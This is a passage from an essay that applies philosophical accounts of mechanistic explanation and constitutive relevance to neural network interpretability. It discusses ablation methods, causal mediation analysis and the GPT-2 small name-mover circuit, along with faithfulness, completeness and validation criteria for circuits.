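Interpretability researchers ran into the same limitation with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often did not check whether the network used what their probes found. For example, if every input to the thirteen-variable network is 0 or 1, k₃ is 1 exactly when the first pair is unequal, so a probe could read the comparison from k₃ without error. Yet setting k₃ and k₄ to zero changes none of the 16 verdicts.

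### Components and background conditions

Interference alone has a different weakness, because a system can depend on things that nobody would include in the mechanism. Psychologists sometimes test memory by asking people to complete a word from its first few letters. They can't do this if their hearts stop, but the heart is not part of the mechanism for completing words. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* describes Craver's solution, which was to use the top-down direction. We can't change someone's heartbeat by changing how they complete words, so the heartbeat is only a background condition.

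Blood flow in the brain fails the test in the other direction. It increases when people perform mental tasks, but preventing the increase would not stop them from performing the tasks. Craver concluded that the increase isn't part of the mechanism either. Baumgartner and Casini point out that he was not entitled to this conclusion if manipulability in only one direction leaves the matter open, and they infer that he must have meant mutual manipulability to be necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues reject this reading and cite several places where his book says "sufficient". They seem right about the official statement, but Craver also needs a way to exclude parts, since his book says that a good explanation includes only the relevant ones.

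The solution for the heart is also imperfect, because a hard enough task can make the heart beat faster. The problem is worse in a language model, where changing one input word changes almost every later activation at least slightly. The top-down direction therefore rules out very few parts unless researchers choose the change carefully, for example by replacing only the names.

The thirteen-variable network suggests a better way to distinguish components from background conditions. Compare the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), for which the right verdicts are "match" and "no match". The variable h₃ is 0 in both cases. Forcing it to 1 flips the verdict on either input, so the network depends on h₃ being 0. But since h₃ is the same for both inputs, it doesn't explain why their verdicts differ. For this contrast, h₃ is a background condition, like the heartbeat. If we instead compare (0,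 0, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 1, 0), h₃ is a component, because it goes from 0 to 1 and the verdict changes as a result.

Whether something is a component or a background condition therefore depends on the contrast we want to explain. The heart is a background condition when we ask why someone completed a word one way rather than another, but a component when we ask why the person fainted. Craver's phrase about the conditions relevant to the request for explanation allows for this, but it doesn't specify how to choose the contrast.

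### What to put in a component's place

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output, usually with zero, the output's average over many inputs, or its value on another input (called resampling). The choice of replacement can determine whether a background condition looks like part of the mechanism.

Suppose a component outputs c = 10 on every input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(c + s − 10), where s is a signal between 0 and 5 from elsewhere. The neuron normally passes on s unchanged. If we set c to zero, the neuron outputs 0 whatever the signal, so the component seems essential. If we replace c with its average or with its value on another input, nothing changes, because both are 10. Zero ablation removes the component's output entirely, while the other two methods test only whether differences in that output between inputs matter, and here there are none. Many networks contain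 such constants, called biases, whose values are set during training.

The choice of inputs to average over also matters. If c were 10 for English text and 0 for French, averaging over English sentences alone would leave the component in the background, but averaging over both languages would not.

The three methods can also disagree when no component is constant, so their disagreement is not simply a sign that zero ablation is the wrong method. The table shows how many of the thirteen-variable network's 16 verdicts change under each method. For resampling, it gives the average over every possible choice of the other input.

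| Replacement | h₁ | k₃ and k₄ together |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 0 |
| Average over the 16 inputs | 8 | 0 |
| Value from another input | 5 | 2 |

Zero ablation of h₁ changes the four verdicts where x₁ is larger than x₂. Replacing h₁ with its average value, 0.25, changes eight other verdicts. No combination of 0s and 1s gives h₁ this value. It would have this value if x₁ were larger than x₂ by 0.25, so the rest of the network responds as if x₁ and x₂ were always unequal. Average ablation is supposed to remove information about the particular input, but here it also adds false information.

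The methods give different results on whether k₃ and k₄ matter at all. Zero and average ablation suggest that they don't. But if we take their values from an input where both pairs are unequal, k₃ and k₄ both become 1. The network then subtracts 1.98 from a sum that is at most 1, so y is 0 and every verdict is "match", which changes eight verdicts.

The network never enters this resampled state on 0s and 1s either, since k₁ and k₂ are both 0 whenever k₃ and k₄ are both 1. But the state is not absurd, because the input (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) would send the same total to y, and "match" would be the right verdict since both pairs are unequal. Resampling shows the role k₃ and k₄ have for a wider range of inputs, which zero ablation on the 16 inputs missed. Zero ablation, by contrast, creates a state in which k₁ is 1 and k₃ is 0, which no input of any kind can produce.

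Resampling is usually the safest of the three methods because it gives each component a value it really takes. It can still combine values that never occur together, and this becomes more likely as researchers resample more components separately. When the methods disagree, the disagreement is worth investigating because it may show that a component is constant, that its average is a value it never takes, or that it matters mainly on inputs outside the dataset.

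### Can anyone intervene on the whole?

The main philosophical objection to mutual manipulability concerns the top-down direction, not the bottom-up one discussed so far. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) explain it with the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The touch makes certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. These events make up the folding.

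To show that these events are constitutively relevant, we would need ideal interventions on the folding. Such an intervention would have to change the events in the cells only by way of changing the folding. But the folding can't change unless something in the plant's parts changes too. Anything that changes the folding must therefore also change at least one part, and there are only three ways this could happen:

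- it changes the folding, which causes the change in the part
- it changes the part, which causes the change in the folding
- it changes both, by separate routes

The first two require causation between a whole and its own part. Most mechanists reject this because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. For example, a nerve impulse can't cause its own rising phase. If the intervention changes the whole and the part by separate routes, it isn't ideal. Lowering the air pressure can't test whether a barometer's reading causes storms for the same reason, since air pressure affects both the reading and the weather.

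Better instruments would not solve this problem, because nothing can satisfy the condition of mutual manipulability. If the condition is necessary for constitutive relevance, then nothing is constitutively relevant to anything, and if it is only sufficient, it never establishes that anything is. Bottom-up experiments avoid this problem, because a drug that blocks the release of potassium can affect the folding through the cells.

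Neural networks illustrate the objection well, because nobody can change what a network does with a given input without changing at least one of its parts. For example, further training can change what GPT-2 small does with the sentence about Mary, but it does so by changing the weights.

Baumgartner and Gebharter tried to turn the difficulty into a criterion. An intervention that changes two variables by separate routes is "fat-handed". They argue that if every possible intervention on the whole is also a fat-handed intervention on one or more of a set of parts, the best explanation is that the parts constitute the whole's behaviour. Krickel objects that this doesn't identify individual components. If someone stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer and also breaks the windscreen, the criterion can't exclude the windscreen from the mechanism that makes the car move. No one can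 try every possible intervention, either. The criterion would be of little help with GPT-2 small, where we already know that any change in behaviour involves a change in some component and want to know which one.

### Parts that lie between input and output

In a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini replied that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so something must be wrong with the critique. That doesn't follow, because the critics can accept the experiments and reject Craver's description of them. But his reply suggests we should look again at what experimenters do when they claim to intervene on a whole.

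Krickel proposes dividing the phenomenon into successive stages. Suppose a mouse is swimming in a pool, searching for a hidden platform. It turns left, this affects the activity of its hippocampus, and that activity later helps it find the platform. Turning left and finding the platform are both parts of the mouse's navigation, but they happen at different times from the hippocampal activity, so one can be its cause and the other its effect. On this view, constitutive relevance is not a causal relation, but experiments reveal it through causal relations between a component and earlier or later stages of the phenomenon.

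This fits a language model writing a long answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so writing "Mary" can affect what a head does a moment later. It fits the prediction of a single token less well, because the only earlier stage of the model's behaviour that could affect the head is the arrival of the input.

Craver, Glennan and Povich start from the arrival of the input. They give up the idea that anyone intervenes on the whole, and describe a phenomenon as a process that runs from an input, ψ_in, to an output, ψ_out. For the worm, these are the touch and the backward movement. They build on Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, and replace mutual manipulability with *matched interlevel experiments*. The following results are together sufficient to show that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant:

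- when an experimenter produces ψ_in but inhibits φ, ψ_out changes or fails to occur
- when an experimenter stimulates φ, ψ_out occurs
- when an experimenter produces ψ_in and ψ_out follows, φ occurs too
- φ is the same kind of activity in all these experiments, with overlapping values

These experiments show that the part's activity is *causally between* the input and the output, and Craver and colleagues hold that this relation is constitutive relevance. None of the experiments requires a whole to cause changes in its parts.

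The matching condition is useful because two experiments can affect the same neuron without producing the same activity in it. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both count as "activating" the neuron, but they may be different activities. Or suppose an experimenter stimulates the ALML neuron so strongly that it dies. Touching the worm with a hair affects the neuron's firing, and firing fast enough can kill the neuron, but the touch can't kill it.

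Activation patching usually keeps a part's value within its normal range, because the value comes from a real run of the network. Steering often doesn't, since researchers may have to add a very large vector to see an effect. Values outside the normal range might explain why turning up Lim and colleagues' deception features made some deceptive responses non-deceptive. Researchers could check by recording the features' normal range during deception and steering only within it.

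Craver and colleagues don't claim that their experiments can detect every component. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other compensates, so the interference experiment may show no effect even though both kidneys normally contribute. Similar compensation in neural networks is called self-repair. The experiments also miss stable structures. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle on which the pedals turn, and a rider can't pedal the bicycle forward without it. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle forward.

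A network's weights, like the bracket, stay fixed while the network runs. This would be a problem for research that looks for mechanisms in the weights, such as the decomposition by Braun and colleagues. One solution is to treat a set of weights as the entity and its multiplication of an input as the activity, since the product changes with the input. A bias has no comparable activity. It is a purely standing condition, and we can only find out that it matters by changing it.

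### The case against the revised account

Baumgartner and Casini replied in 2025 that the new account abandons what made the old one interesting. They argue that touching the worm doesn't change the phenomenon, because the phenomenon is now the relation between touch and movement. An experimenter would have to do something like rewire the worm's brain to change that relation. The new account is therefore reduced to a search for the causes that lie between an input and an output, for which statisticians already have good methods. It also gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant, so we can't use it to check whether an explanation includes only the relevant parts.

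Baumgartner and Casini also find "causally between" unclear. It might mean only that the part lies on some causal path from input to output. But then the matching condition has no purpose, since such a path can exist even if the input never changes the part enough to affect the output. It might instead mean that the input can affect the output through the part. They show that the experiments are not sufficient to establish this. In their counterexample, the input affects the part only under one set of background conditions, and the part affects the output only under others. If an experimenter happens to run each experiment under the conditions where the effect it tests for occurs, the part passes all of them, even though the input never affects the output through it.

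A language model could contain such a component, for example a head that responds to names only in French sentences but whose output affects the answer only in English ones. Recordings on French text and ablations on English text would wrongly suggest that the head helps carry information about names to the answer. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the same pair of inputs for all the experiments. They can keep a network's weights and inputs identical each time, whereas biologists can rarely restore an animal to exactly the same state before every test.

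The bracket suggests a third reading, on which standing conditions also count. Baumgartner and Casini object that pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between anything. If we count it anyway, it seems we must also count gravity and road friction. Craver's original requirement that X be part of S would have excluded these, but Craver and colleagues dropped it as unnecessary, which was probably a mistake. The requirement is easy to restore, at least for networks, because a network's specification lists its weights and biases but not its power supply.

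Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, goes further and argues that once Craver and colleagues identify constitutive relevance with causal betweenness, nothing distinctively constitutive is left. The classic experiments on nerve impulses satisfy the new criteria, and they establish causal mediation, meaning that one thing affects another through something in between. Şerban doesn't see this as a reason to abandon mechanistic research, whose explanatory power comes from researchers' skill in investigating complex causal structures at several scales.

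### Causal mediation in a feedforward network

A feedforward network is a good test of the dispute because information flows through it in only one direction. The thirteen-variable network is feedforward, and so is GPT-2 small when it predicts a single token. In a "top-down" experiment on such a network, researchers change the input and record what a component does. The input is an ordinary earlier cause of the component's activation, not the behaviour of the whole network. The activation is in turn an ordinary earlier cause of the output.

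Together, the top-down and bottom-up experiments amount to what statisticians call causal mediation analysis. Mueller and colleagues propose it as a common framework for interpretability research, and credit a 2020 paper by Vig and co-authors with popularising its use on neurons and attention heads. If m is some measure of the output on input x, z is a component's activation, z₁ is its normal value and z₂ is a replacement, the component's indirect effect is:

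IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks an intervention, and choosing an ablation method means choosing z₂. Zero ablation and mean ablation of the same head therefore measure two different indirect effects.

The standard definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl among others, sets z₂ to the value the component would have had on a particular alternative input. The effect then measures how much of the difference between the two inputs reaches the output through the component. Patching in the component's value from the alternative input measures this, but zero ablation does so only if that value is zero.

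We can run the whole procedure on the thirteen-variable network with the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Without patching, y is 0 on the first input ("match") and 0.01 on the second ("no match"). The last two columns show y after we patch in the component's value from the other input.

| Component | Value on (0, 0, 0, 0) | Value on (1, 0, 0, 0) | Patched y on (0, 0, 0, 0) | Patched y on (1, 0, 0, 0) |
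|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| k₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both h₁ and k₁ pass all the matched experiments. They change with the input, and patching either one flips the verdict in both directions. The background condition h₃ does not change, so patching it has no effect. k₃ is like blood flow, since it changes with the input but patching it never changes the verdict. As the last column shows, though, k₃ would matter a great deal if we wanted to explain the exact value of y and not just the verdict.

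No step in this procedure required intervening on the network as a whole, so it doesn't matter that such interventions are impossible. Şerban also seems to be right that the evidence is entirely causal. We can answer part of Baumgartner and Casini's complaint about irrelevant parts because, with only 16 inputs, we could patch a component's value from every input into every other one. If the verdict never changed, then the component by itself would mediate no difference between verdicts on those inputs. We can't do this for all the texts that GPT-2 small might receive, but researchers can test a component on many pairs of sentences that differ only in the names.

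The word "constitutive" is still useful, because it separates how a network works from how it came to be that way. The training run that set the weights and the person who typed the sentence are also causes of the network's answer, but they aren't parts of the network. A constitutive explanation includes only the causes inside the system, between its input and its output. For a feedforward network, that restriction may be all the word adds. Craver hoped for more in 2007, when he meant constitutive relevance to be a different relation from causation.

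The more serious difficulty is that a component can lie causally between input and output without explaining much about how the model works. If we copy GPT-2 small's entire residual stream after layer 6, at every position, from one sentence into another of the same length, the model gives exactly the output it would have given for the first sentence. The whole residual stream after that layer therefore mediates every difference between the two outputs, whatever capacity we are studying. It passes the matched experiments perfectly but explains almost nothing about how the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component that someone has already picked out. It doesn't determine whether a smaller component, or a different way of dividing the network, would explain more.

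We also can't find out how a mechanism is organised by adding up the effects of its parts. In the table, patching k₁ alone into (0, 0, 0, 0) raises y to 1, but changing the input raises y only to 0.01, because k₃ rises together with k₁ and cancels 99% of k₁'s effect. To explain the 0.01, we have to patch k₁ and k₃ together and see how they combine.

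## What evidence shows what a part does, and not only that it matters?

In the thirteen-variable network, zeroing h₁ and h₂ changes eight verdicts, and so does zeroing k₁ and k₂, although h₁ and h₂ compare two inputs while k₁ and k₂ compare the results of two comparisons. We can tell these roles apart by which verdicts change. Without h₁ and h₂, the network is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, sometimes answering "match" when it shouldn't and sometimes failing to when it should. When k₁ and k₂ are zeroed instead, all its mistakes are false "match" answers.

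*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A component is relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs. In the paper's example, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches impairs their singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. The paper recommends stating the supposed operation first, then deriving from it where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

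### A circuit for finishing a sentence

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2022 is a good test of this advice, because few claims about what the parts of a language model do have received as much scrutiny from other researchers. However, the model was already old and small by then.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences like the one about Mary and John from 15 templates, using random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Their main measure, the difference between the two names' logits, therefore captures a narrow capacity. It shows which of the two names the model rates higher, but not how much probability the model gives to a name at all.

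Their proposed algorithm, shown in the earlier flow chart, removes any name that appears twice and gives the one that is left. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output. They first found the Name Mover Heads, then looked for heads that affect where the Name Mover Heads attend, and then for heads that affect those. The table gives the result for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

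| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | at "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Mover Heads away from the first |
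| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it |

The other ten heads are the two Negative Name Mover Heads and eight backups. The backups copy names mainly when researchers have ablated the Name Mover Heads.

Experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads show how two possible roles can be separated. Patching these heads made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So the S-Inhibition Heads matter, but they could be passing on either which name to avoid ("John") or which place to avoid (the fourth word). In an ordinary sentence, both pick out the same word. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is where "Mary" stands in the original. The table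 shows the logit difference in the original sentences after each kind of patch.

| Name signalled | Correct place | Other name's place |
|---|---|---|
| the repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals have an effect, but place has the larger one. Changing only the place makes the model prefer "John", while changing only the name does not. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads seem to supply the place and not the name. Patching in outputs with the wrong place lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did, while patching in outputs with a different name in the same place lowered it less than 8% as much. So instead of describing the step as "remove any name that appears twice", it would be more accurate to say that the model finds where the repeated name first appeared and avoids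 that place.

### The circuit as a functional analysis

We can now fill in Cummins's analysis A for the capacity ψ of preferring the right name. Some heads detect the repetition and locate the earlier occurrence, others use that location to direct attention, and others copy the name that receives it. Relative to A, the function of head 3.0 is to signal where a repeated word appeared before, and that of head 9.9 is to copy names. The order also matters, because where the Name Mover Heads attend depends on the S-Inhibition Heads' output.

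Craver would want three descriptions of head 9.9, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

In the *contextual* description, the head receives a signal about where not to attend, attends to the remaining name and raises that name's logit. Path patching supports the first and last parts of this description by showing that the S-Inhibition Heads affect the head's attention and that the head directly affects the logits.

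The *isolated* description is that the head adds to the residual stream a vector that favours the name it attends to. Besides the copying test, Wang and colleagues checked this on whole sentences and found that the more a Name Mover Head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified all three heads as name copiers from their weights alone. It also found that each head implements many other relations, so "copies names" is true of head 9.9 by itself but is only part of a complete isolated description.

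The *constitutive* description has to explain how the head's own matrices produce this behaviour. For the choice of where to attend, there is a good method. Before scaling, the score that decides how much position t attends to position s is x(t)ᵀ Ω x(s), where Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, split Ω into pairs of directions, so that the score becomes a sum:

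Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · x(t)) (vₖ · x(s))

A term is large when one position contains the direction uₖ and the other contains its partner vₖ. Franco and colleagues then worked out which earlier components had written those directions, and found that most of the signals in their circuits used a single pair. The copying half of head 9.9 is less well understood. The product W_O W_V is easy to write down, but listing its entries doesn't explain how it sends each name to itself.

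### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole against three criteria. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit, at each position, with an average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. But a simplified circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. If faithfulness were the only criterion, we would have to prefer the smaller circuit.

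*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one route would be perfectly faithful, yet it would leave out half the mechanism. To expose this, we can remove the same components from the circuit and from the model. If we remove the route that the circuit contains, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore required that, for every set of heads K in the circuit C, the circuit without K should perform like the model M without K. With F as the average logit difference, this means keeping the following small:

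|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

There are too many sets to try them all. For the full circuit, random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst set found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. The full circuit improves on the simplified one, which did badly even with random sets and whole classes, but neither is complete.

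*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some others are removed. For example, the circuit without heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 has a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well reduces it to 0.24. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's performance.

All three scores also depend on the blocks of neurons working normally, because Wang and colleagues left them running. When they knocked out every block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The analysis of the 26 heads explains how information about the names moves between positions, but it treats the neurons as an unexplained background condition.

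### Where the 87% comes from

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes that all seemed reasonable, and the score changed a great deal. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used values from single sentences instead of averages, and ablated heads at every position instead of only where the circuit leaves them out. Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

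A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. If we divide first, we get 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and their circuit matches the model much better on average than sentence by sentence. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

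Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. If we want the circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name, we should use zero ablation, which removes the information that a name comes next. If we want only the part that chooses between names, we should use averages from similar sentences, which preserve that information. They support this conclusion with tiny transformers whose algorithms are known because people wrote them as programs. Three automatic methods of finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was defined as the connections needed under the kind of ablation the methods used.

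This is a problem for "87%" as a measure of how true the circuit is, but a smaller one for functional analysis, which is always relative to a capacity. The ablation method helps specify that capacity, which Cummins calls ψ, so researchers who report a score without the method leave ψ incompletely specified.

### Sentences that the algorithm should get wrong

A better test of an analysis is whether it predicts what the model does with new inputs. For example, when both names appear twice, the flow chart that removes every repeated name gives no answer, but the one that removes only the most recent name still gives "Mary".

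Neither is right. When Wang and colleagues added sentences that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The added length alone doesn't explain this, since a similar sentence about John reduced the errors to 0.4%. So repeating the right name makes errors more common, as expected from the first flow chart, but the model still usually prefers the right name.

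Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave such sentences to the whole model and to the circuit alone. The table shows the average logit differences.

| Sentences | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the whole model on exactly the sentences that the circuit's algorithm shouldn't be able to handle. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit alone. The Duplicate Token Heads belong to the circuit only at the second "John", so the procedure replaces their output everywhere else with averages. This blocks all information about the repeated "Mary", so the experimenters have in effect decided in advance that the circuit will always suppress "John".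 In the whole model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", which may be why the model's preference weakens without disappearing.

When Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits for these sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping with the original circuit's. They take this as a sign that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. I think the heads' roles generalise but the published circuit does not. The description "reports where a repeated word appeared before" fits what the heads do in the new sentences, as long as we let it apply to "Mary" as well.

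### Different inputs, different circuits

If the heads and connections in a circuit depend on the sentences researchers use to find them, there may be no single circuit. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence, using a single run of the model and no patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the template instead.

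Head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but it receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of it. This can't work when the right name comes first, so the model relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted them better than chance, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact words. But *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had found something similar with sparse autoencoders. The features it found largely agreed with the roles that Wang and colleagues gave to heads, and when the right name came second, a feature for consecutive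 entities helped the Name Mover Heads find it. The isolated description of head 9.9 therefore still holds when the order of the names changes, but the contextual description has to change.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a simpler task, in which a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The task stayed the same while the words varied from rare to common, in four frequency bands plus a mixed set. Running an automatic search three times for each set in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

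The circuits do not seem to be specialised by band, although those from the same band had slightly more connections in common than those from different bands. In the largest model, adding the connections found only for one band to the connections shared by all raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. A specialised part should help much less on the other bands. Only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections turned up in all three runs of the search within a band, yet a circuit from one run worked just as well on the data from another. The search seems to return a more or less arbitrary selection from interchangeable routes. To check the method, the researchers trained small models that did use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

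The study also found that a circuit can look better than it is when researchers keep every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected, as they often do. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points.

Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit for one order of names works on the other. They base their case for two mechanisms on a difference in connections and on what passes along those connections, but this test would make it much stronger.

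Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the arbitrary choices. Their method deletes examples at random from the dataset, runs an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if nearly all the runs include it. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the required share of runs, the result is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same under any r additions, removals or substitutions in the dataset, where r is the following number rounded down:

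log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Covering more changes requires deleting more of the data each time. On sentences like the one about Mary, the circuit found by an ordinary search needed 30% of GPT-2 small's connections to get every answer right, while the certified circuit needed 13%.

A guarantee that a circuit is stable doesn't show what its connections do. Requiring stability may also remove parts that matter. If two routes are interchangeable and the search picks each about half the time, certification drops both. The circuits evidently kept enough to do this task, but Anani and colleagues measure success by accuracy, and being more accurate than the model doesn't clearly make a circuit a better explanation of it. On one set of difficult photographs, their certified circuits for an image classifier scored 94% where the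 whole network scored 7%, so the circuits don't explain why the network fails on these photographs.

### Testing a claim about a role

To apply Cummins's definition, we have to check that the part x can φ, that the analysis A appeals to this, and that A "appropriately and adequately" accounts for the system's capacity. Researchers now have tests for most of this.

We can test whether x can φ only if φ is stated precisely. *Implementational Mode*, an online guide that cites both Cummins and Craver, objects to saying that head 9.9's function is "to move names", because this doesn't specify what the head should output for a given input. A better claim would be that the head adds a vector proportional to its attention to a word, in the direction that raises that word's logit. This gives a number for every input, which we can compare with the head's actual output on text not used to develop the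 claim. Wang and colleagues provide some of this evidence, since they tested many names and found that the Name Mover Heads also help to predict the next word in repeated sequences of random tokens. But with a correlation of 0.81, the head could also be doing other things.

We can test whether A really appeals to φ by replacing the component with its description. For head 9.9, we would remove the head, add the vector that the formula predicts, and check whether the margin in favor of "Mary" stays the same. Ablation can't test this, because it removes everything the head does, including anything the description leaves out. If the replacement works, then copying is the only thing about the head that the capacity depends on. This conclusion covers only one ψ, because the same replacement could still ruin the model's performance on other sentences, where the head's other relations matter. *Implementational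 Mode* treats a successful replacement as necessary for a claim about function, and by that standard the published evidence on head 9.9 is incomplete.

"Adequately" is the hardest part to make precise, because it concerns the whole analysis. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms for it. They divide the network into steps and divide its description into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the description's terms, and another translates back. At every step, each of the following must hold for all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

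- *Prefix equivalence*: if we run both from the input up to this step, the network's translated activations match the description's values.
- *Component equivalence*: if we give this step of the description the network's translated activations from the step before, its result matches the network's.
- *Prefix replaceability*: if the description does everything up to and including this step and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
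- *Component replaceability*: if the description does only this step and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.

The first two axioms compare what happens inside, while the last two compare outputs. The thirteen-variable network shows why we need both kinds. Suppose someone describes its first step, which computes h₁ to h₄, as counting the 1s in the input, and the remainder as outputting "match" if the count is even. This description is false but passes both replaceability tests on all 16 inputs. If we translate every even count into all zeros and every odd count into h₁ = 1 with the rest zero, the remainder of the network gives the right output. Replacing the remainder with an even-or-odd check on the number of nonzero values among h₁ to h₄ also works, because that number is even exactly when the count of 1s is even.

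The mistake shows up in the equivalence tests. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both make h₁ to h₄ zero, so no translation of those values can give a count of 0 for the first input and 4 for the second. The best translation gets the count wrong on six of the 16 inputs. But if we describe the first step as comparing the two pairs, all four axioms hold with no errors.

The prefix axioms are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole description could be wrong on as many as 20%, even though every step looks accurate by itself. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of how a small transformer does modular addition had offered the kind of evidence the component axioms call for, but not the kind the prefix axioms do. They report that this analysis satisfies their axioms, as does their own account of a transformer that decides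 whether simple logical formulas can be true. Both models are small and do a single task. Nobody could yet apply the axioms to the name circuit, because its current description leaves out what the blocks of neurons contribute at each step.

The remaining principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* are less formal but cover more of the research:

- Results depend on the method of measurement.
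- The choice of part (a neuron, a head, a feature) is a hypothesis.
- A network may contain information that it doesn't use.
- Knowing the parts' roles is different from knowing how those roles depend on one another.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, and revise their choice of parts if necessary.

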